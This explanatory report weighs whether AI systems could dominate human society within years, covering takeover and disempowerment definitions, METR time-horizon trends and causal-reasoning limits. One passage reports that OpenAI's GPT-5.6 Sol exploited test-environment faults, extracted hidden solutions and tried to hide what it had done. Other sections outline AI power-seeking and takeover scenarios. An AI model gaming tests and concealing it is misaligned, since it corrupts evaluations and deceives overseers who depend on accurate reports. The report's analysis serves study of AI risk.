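# Will AI Systems Dominate Human Society Within Years? The Arguments and the Evidence

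## What the claim says and what it takes to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now build general-purpose models, each of which can do many kinds of this work. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some researchers expect future models to overpower or displace human decision-making within a few years. Others think that the models only fit patterns in their training data, or that capable AI will spread slowly through society and stay under human control.

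Much of the quarrel turns on two words, "near-term" and "dominate". People use both for quite different things, sometimes in the same conversation.

### What "near-term" can mean

In November 2026 some of the shortest dates came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, speaks of a possible AI takeover within three years, which La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) notes is a subjective estimate. According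 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear rogue superintelligence used to say it was perhaps a decade away and now talk of the next few years, while claims of a few months remain outliers.

So "within years" is best read as within about ten. Academic philosophers sometimes allow more time, and one argument for "near-term" human disempowerment sets its deadline at 2100. Evidence about 2027 has little bearing on that argument, which also gives no reason to expect disempowerment in 2027.

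A forecast with a date also has to specify the event. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026): the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, the moment when AI does all AI research without people, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a takeover that everyone can see. These could happen years apart. A forecast that AI research will be automated in 2027 is about capability, and it supports a conclusion about who runs society only with further premises. Mowshowitz also reproduces an exchange that shows how easily people confuse the two. After Lifland wrote that he worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee remarked that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean something much milder and slower.

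### What "dominate" can mean

Domination here means that AI systems, not people, decide the main course of society, and that people cannot reverse this. Christiano's definition of takeover, as La Nouvelle Tribune gives it, covers the first condition, that AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. The second condition, irreversibility, matters just as much. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations is not dominated, because it can take the task back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. By this definition, people could be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and prosperous.

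In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power. In the first, which he calls domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. (A basketball coach also has power over a team, but with the players' consent and for their benefit, so Bales does not count that as disempowerment.) In the second, incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent life, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. In the third, disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. Irreversible disenfranchisement comes closest to domination as this report defines it.

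Dominance also comes in degrees. Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, observes that an elected government is "mostly in power" in its country, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. An AI system with as much power as an elected government and one limited only by the laws of physics would both "dominate", but evidence that made the first plausible might have almost no bearing on the second.

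Domination could arrive suddenly or gradually. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power against human resistance, or before anyone can resist. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an influential statement of the argument, deals with a similar scenario, in which people lose control of AI systems and the systems disempower them. In a gradual loss of influence, firms, ministries and armies hand one decision after another to software without any seizure of power, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer have the institutions or the understanding to change course.

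A different claim is that a government, a company or a small group will use obedient AI systems to overpower everyone else. Newspapers and politicians often confuse this claim with the others. Most people would lose their influence, but some humans would still decide the course of society. Evidence for one claim can also be evidence against the other. For example, a reliable method of keeping AI systems obedient would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would also give a would-be dictator the obedient systems he needs.

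### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Developers choose the network's layout and the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody writes rules for how the network will answer a question.

Training begins by teaching the network to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If that probability was 20 percent, the penalty is about 1.6, and if it was 90 percent, the penalty is about 0.1. An algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty, adjusts all the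 weights slightly, and repeats the process with more text.

Training a large network is like fitting a straight line to points on a graph. One takes a formula with adjustable numbers, measures the misfit, and changes the numbers until the misfit is small. A line has two such numbers and a large network has billions, but the principle is the same, so "curve-fitting" is a fair description. As a criticism, the word also implies that the model has matched the data without grasping what produced them. A wiggly curve can pass through every point on a graph and go badly wrong just beyond the last one. Critics expect language models to fail in the same way on problems unlike those in their training text.

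The criticism describes how developers found the weights but leaves open what the finished network computes. Take sums such as 348 + 275. A network could lower its penalty by storing the answers that occur in the text. It could also do so by settling on weights that carry out addition, and then it would get sums right that nobody had ever written down. Researchers do find that training produces structure nobody programmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of image models whose early layers may learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects. Researchers have to find out by experiment how often language models learn a general procedure, and for which problems.

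Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, comes next. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers first based the scores on which answers people preferred, and used them to turn text predictors into chatbots such as ChatGPT. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. Developers have used such checks to train reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

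This second stage weakens the comparison with a fitted line, because the model is no longer trained to match text that somebody wrote. It can earn its reward with a solution that appears nowhere in the training text. A critic can reply that training now fits the weights to a score instead of a text, and only on tasks that developers can score. Much important work, such as running a ministry, has no quick and reliable score.

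The trained model still only puts out text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that treats certain outputs as commands, such as searching the web or running code. The program carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The model's weights don't have to change. But because the program acts on the model's outputs, a mistake can delete a company's files rather than just produce a bad paragraph.

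### The five steps

For AI to dominate society within years, five things have to be true:

1. AI systems become capable enough to run, or to overpower, the institutions that people now run.
2. Their abilities carry over from training tasks and tests to unfamiliar situations in the world.
3. This happens fast enough to count as near-term.
4. The systems seek power, or people hand it to them.
5. People fail to prevent the outcome and fail to reverse it.

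Researchers use three terms for high levels of AI, each with a different meaning. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, so a system could qualify without matching people at everything. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. Usage varies a good deal. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, apply "AGI" to systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, whereas Vinding, in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, requires a machine at least as good as any human at any cognitive task, which is close to superintelligence. Two forecasters who disagree only about the definition can therefore give dates for "AGI" ten years apart.

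It also isn't obvious that domination requires any of the three. Bales allows that several systems, each better than people in a different field, might seize power together if they could cooperate. He also cautions that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

The curve-fitting objection applies to the second step. That step is separate from the first because a high score on a test shows capability on that test, but a takeover, or even running a port competently, consists largely of situations that nobody has written a test for.

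The third step, pace, depends on how quickly developers can build more capable systems and how quickly firms and public bodies put them into everyday use, which is called diffusion. Development could speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. If this made progress faster and faster, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Slow diffusion would hold back a gradual loss of influence, since people cannot lose influence to systems they have not installed. It offers less protection against a sudden takeover by a system that has never left its developer's computers.

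The fourth step has two halves, and only the first requires AI systems to have aims of their own. Money, computing power and political influence help with many different goals, so a system pursuing almost any goal might have reason to acquire them. If developers have also failed to give it the goal they intended (researchers call this misalignment), it might use that power against people. Bales sets out this reasoning but doubts parts of it, and he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. In the second half, a company may, for example, hand its purchasing to an AI system because its competitors have done so and being slower would hurt its business.

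On the last step, the two sides hold almost opposite views of how failure works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) lays out the reasoning of two computer scientists premise by premise. Yann LeCun expects every dangerous use of AI to meet a countermeasure, as spam did with spam filters, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to running the most complex software ever written for a century or more without a single bug, with no second chance after a mistake. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

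### Where the camps part

Someone who claims that AI will dominate within years has to defend all five steps, so a sceptic needs to reject only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance of all five is then about 33 percent. If the same person thinks people would very probably stop a takeover, and lowers the last figure to 10 percent, the total drops to about 4 percent. The estimate for the fifth step has to assume a world that already contains very capable, power-seeking or powerful AI, because the first four steps have come true. A person who pictures today's chatbots instead will get a misleadingly low total. Carlsmith, who assigns such probabilities himself, warns that they are subjective and that the claims they apply to are loosely defined.

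Rejecting the third step removes only the date from the claim. Someone who thinks AI will take fifty years to reach the necessary level denies "within years" but may still accept "eventually". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years but don't necessarily reject that it is possible, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish's summary of a debate between Kapoor and Lifland. Their paper "AI as Normal Technology" also disputes the fifth step. It denies that more capable systems automatically become more powerful, because institutions decide what a system may do.

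Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, to which one can add two groups that matter for the date:

- The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and that extinction or permanent disempowerment will follow.
- The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else, which is rule by people.
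- The replacement doctrine, the broadest of the three, holds that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the political and economic order.
- Critics of present methods hold that systems trained in this way will never become general, whatever their scores.
- A middle group, which Mother Jones describes, takes AI's abilities and dangers seriously and doubts that progress will run away.

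Mowshowitz argues in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that sincere disagreements about AI usually come down to how capable people expect it to become. That explains much of the list, but the first two doctrines largely agree about future capability and disagree about control. Koçak and colleagues also found more than one source of division when they used language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from many interviews on one podcast. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over cause and effect, and seldom over current facts. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of the field, but if the pattern holds more widely, it would explain why new test results so rarely end the argument.

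Different evidence bears on different steps:

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Trends in test scores; theoretical arguments about the limits of present methods | Whether the trends will continue to the level that domination requires |
| 2. Unfamiliar situations | Experiments that alter familiar problems or examine a model's inner workings; results on problems new to the systems | How far success in one field extends to others |
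| 3. Pace | AI companies' records of their own research; mathematical models of self-improvement; data on work and the economy | Whether a recent rate will last |
| 4. Power | Philosophical arguments about goals; cases in which agents went beyond their permissions | Whether much more capable systems would act in the same way |
| 5. Human failure | The response of companies and governments to such cases | Whether people could recover from a far larger failure |

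Forecasts and expert surveys relate to all five rows of the table, since a person who names a date has usually combined judgements about several of them. The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Researchers can test existing systems, but for risks from future capabilities, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, they depend on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

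## Measured growth in what AI systems can do

Most of the evidence on the first step, capability, comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score one model after another. Raw scores are a poor way to track progress over time, because a gain of twenty points on a law exam has no obvious equivalent in programming, and because once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. Two organisations have tried to build more durable measures. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, combines many benchmarks into one score.

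### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents often have the skill or knowledge for each step but go wrong when they have to string many steps together. METR therefore chose length as its measure.

The measurement starts with people. METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives the range in the original set of 170 tasks: spotting a suspicious file takes seconds, while speeding up code for a graphics processor takes about eight hours. The model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, inside a program that lets it act as an agent. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

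P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human working time. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The parameter b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's original estimates of 289 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one, so b × (log2 289 − log2 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The two base-2 logarithms differ by 3.42, so b is about 0.4.

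The slope is shallow, with each doubling of a task's length cutting the odds of success by only about a third. On this curve Opus 4.5 would complete 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 22 percent of forty-hour ones, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about seven seconds. That last figure is an illustration, because a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do whatever a person does in five hours, or that it works for five hours, since task length is measured by how long a person takes.

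### The series and its doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of the more recent models in January, using a larger suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The first five rows below come from that update. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder).

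| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | spring 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
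| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The doubling time of this series depends on the starting year. METR's January update gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. In the AI Futures Project's April forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) settled on a current doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. A 196-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, a four-month doubling time by eight, and an 89-day doubling time by about seventeen.

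The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old suite, METR would have estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made growth across the same models look faster.

By then the best models could complete almost all of METR's tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". METR published a new measurement in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these rapidly improving capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks than before, and some abilities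 are still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites figures from The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Going from Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours would take about 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach a month in 13 to 14 months, in the first half of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 24 months, until early 2028. METR's own extrapolation in 2025 put that point between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae reported. Even the slower rate now gives an earlier date because the horizon has already risen faster than the old line. But a model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks. If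 b stayed near 0.4, it would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 hours.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar curve, but with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. Epoch assumes that each model has one overall ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the slope multiplied by the gap between ability and difficulty. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, but models can be compared without having a benchmark in common. If models A and B have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C have scores on a hard one, B's two scores put A and C on the same scale. The index can therefore continue after models score near the maximum on an old benchmark,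 as long as harder ones exist. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by assigning set scores to two reference models.

The top score began rising roughly twice as fast in early 2024, as the blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out. The pace has held fairly steady since then. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

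*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, repeats a rule of thumb that each doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon corresponds to a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to the recent METR estimates. This match supports the figures less than it seems to, because the rule itself comes from METR's sample of models.

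It also shows that a straight line on the ECI chart, meaning a steady gain in points, corresponds to exponential growth in task length. An intelligence explosion should bend the line upwards. The increase from 14 to 16.4 doesn't count as such a bend, because it is too small and the two figures come from different versions of the index. However, Anthropic's internal index has risen faster.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has even steps like the degrees on a thermometer. The move from one-hour to two-hour tasks might be a larger or smaller gain in ability than the move from one-week to two-week tasks. Whether ability is "growing exponentially" then depends partly on the units used. The objection applies less to forecasts stated in those units, such as the date when AI systems will be able to do month-long programming tasks.

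The speed-up since 2024 may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to training by reward. It found none in a fourth measure, which tests models without outside tools, but that measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

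### Computing power and spending

Developers achieve much of this growth by using more computing power. Larger networks, more training text, longer runs of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer all require more computation. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that computing power historically grew three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons grew at about the same rate.

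After 2024, horizons grew faster without a matching jump in the growth of computing power. The post's explanation is that reinforcement learning at first used a small share of the total computing power, so companies could multiply the amount many times over before the total rose much. They can do this only once, because when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow no faster than the total. The post therefore predicted that the seven-month pace would return in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord puts more weight on the computing power that models use while they answer, which would also point to a return to slower progress. If The Information's figure of 3.6 months is right, the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

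Cost is a more distant limit on this growth. If computing power grows three- to fourfold a year for five years, it increases roughly 240 to 1,000 times. Cheaper chips can offset part of the cost, but continuing past 2030 would still require trillions of dollars, by the post's estimate. If AI systems have not become far more capable by then, progress would depend more on better methods and chips, and would probably slow.

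Researchers disagree about how much spending explains the latest gains. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms over the next twelve months, though with little confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check either finding.

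### How precise the horizons are

The upper end of the time horizon series is based on very few tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The Decoder notes that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

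A small suite of tasks is also easy to game. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range that the best models of 2025 had reached. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer that trains heavily on similar problems could raise its models' measured time horizon, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth doesn't depend on those few tasks, because it also draws on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. This reply supports the long-term trend more than it supports the accuracy of any single recent measurement.

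The human times are another source of error, because METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) let those times vary and recalculated the horizons and their doubling time. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noisy task lengths could cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the cut could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

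These results fit with the larger shift that METR saw when it changed its task suite, though ErnestScribbler kept the suite and varied the human times. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate and moves the dates only a little. If the doubling time is four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts them by about five months. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the shape of the trend. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but could not test.

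Cheating can make these measurements unreliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model exploited faults in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. The Decoder reports that its measured time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The higher figure is more than four doublings above the lower, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR rejected both as measures of real ability, and judged from other evidence that the model was not far above its rivals.

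### From test tasks to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often post METR's chart to suggest that models will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if its time horizons are accurate, its tasks resemble real work, and the success rate is high enough to be useful.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee, but it can be good enough when failure has minor consequences and someone can recognise a right answer. If four attempts were independent, a model with a 50 percent success rate would get at least one right 94 percent of the time. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure is lower. Software often allows such retries, unlike a military operation. The horizon at 80 percent success is shorter but has also grown, from a few seconds in early 2020 to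 about four hours with Mythos Preview, on the chart that Naam reproduces.

The difference between tests and work is harder to deal with. METR's tasks are well defined and self-contained, and a program can usually score them. Lee points out that at work, goals change along the way, other people are involved, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. The horizon can also be far shorter outside software. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. OpenAI found that in a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which ought to track its length, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

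SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows how automatic scoring can overstate a model's ability. Its problems are real bugs from public software projects whose original fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training (data contamination). A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. Yet maintainers of such projects rejected half of the passing fixes because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

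Flaws can also hold scores down, for example when a faulty test rejects a good answer. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 when it revised its suite, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to exploit or the scoring contained errors. Combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, dilutes the effect of one bad benchmark but doesn't help if contamination inflates most of them. The risk of contamination is one reason benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and FrontierMath keep problems private.

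Naam compares the charts with records of what AI companies' own staff ask agents to do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

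Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for testing this. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on real tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting these rates into METR's formula, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of five months, only somewhat slower than on METR's tests. By the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon hardly changed, rising from roughly 13 minutes to 16.

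On this rough reading, agents at OpenAI got much better at sometimes finishing long jobs and only a little better at reliably finishing short ones. Two data points per month are weak evidence, especially for a curve extrapolated down to tasks of a few minutes. The Russian report also notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they began delegating harder work, the figures would understate the gain.

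Results from tests that imitate open-ended work are consistent with Naam's view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of near-term superintelligence, told MIT Technology Review that the result did not surprise him and that far more such work is needed.

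METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark, the budget at which an AI agent stops being cheaper than a human for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each one-percent speed-up. Six AI models tried to improve on an already highly tuned record, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their break-even budgets ranged from nothing to $3,300, which is small for a research project. However, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

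### What a trend line can say about the future

Over a year or so, extrapolating the trend has worked better than expecting growth to slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, raising the old trend's figure of somewhat less than 20 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon of a working week reported in November is accurate, it is near the top of the forecast's likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Nothing in the measurements so far suggests that growth will stop soon, so anyone who expects it to stop needs another reason, such as the limits on reinforcement learning and spending.

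If task length keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from a 40-hour working week to an 80,000-hour working life in under four years. METR could not time people on tasks that long. Organisations do work on that scale, and their members divide it up, argue about it and change its aims as they go, so one person's hours are no longer a sensible unit. Extending the trend also assumes that its causes stay the same, so it can't be used to predict whether AI research will speed itself up or whether the money will run out first.

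The most important unknown in predicting when AI might dominate is how progress on tests relates to progress on real work. If real work lags by Naam's factor of 33 but improves at the same rate, the delay is five doublings, or about 20 months. If reliability on messy tasks grows much more slowly, as the 80 percent figures from OpenAI tentatively suggest, the delay lengthens every year, and a date read off METR's chart could be wrong by decades.

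## Theoretical arguments that present methods cannot become general

A trend can continue for years and then hit a limit that did not show in the earlier data. Several researchers claim to have found such a limit by reasoning about how AI systems learn or produce their output. If one of them is right, current trends will slow before AI systems can run the institutions that people now run. Some of the claims concern only systems that predict text, while others would rule out human-level intelligence in any computer.

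### Pearl and the three levels of causal questions

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, gave the best-known statement of the curve-fitting objection. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that the achievements of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) "amount to just curve fitting". He was impressed by how many problems curve-fitting had solved, but he said it could never answer a whole class of questions, and he called this "a mathematical fact, not opinion".

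Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association**, written P(y | x), is what seeing one thing tells us about another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)), is what happens if somebody acts. A shop can't learn from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers may react differently from the way they did when prices rose before.
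- **Counterfactual**, written P(y_x | x′, y′), is what would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ are what did happen. For example, would this patient's headache have gone away without the aspirin?

Answering a question takes information from the same level or a higher one.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the levels with an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and nearly all of them do. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive.

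At the level of association, the drug looks excellent, because 74 percent of the patients who took it survived, against 32 percent of those who did not. But if a health official gave it to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody took it. The records are misleading because doctors gave the drug mostly to the people it helps. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died and killed about 89 percent of those who lived. No experiment can measure these last two figures directly, since nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently.

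A learner that saw only who took the drug and who survived could fit those records perfectly and still recommend a disastrous policy. The same records would come from a hospital where doctors gave out the drug at random and it did raise survival from 32 to 74 percent. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every system of causes and effects, data from one level don't determine the answers to questions at higher levels. ("Almost every" means that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception.) Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power helps.

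Knowledge from outside the data can help. If the records include blood pressure, and a researcher knows that this is what doctors use to decide whom to treat, she can compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Averaging these comparisons over all patients gives the correct 25 and 40 percent. Bareinboim and colleagues develop general methods of this sort, all of which require some prior knowledge of the causes.

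People disagree about whether the theorem describes language models, though nobody disputes the theorem itself. Pearl's criticism applies to systems that optimise some property of observed data without reference to the outside world. But the text that language models learn from also describes interventions. A medical paper reports what happened when researchers gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, and a programmer's message reports what happened after she changed a line of code. The model gets these results second-hand, and only for interventions that somebody tried and wrote up. An agent can also intervene for itself by running code and observing the result. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves list reinforcement learning under intervention.

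In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to experiment just by studying experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to test what it affected, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The learner only imitated records of the expert. In all of those records, D had no direct or indirect influence on E.

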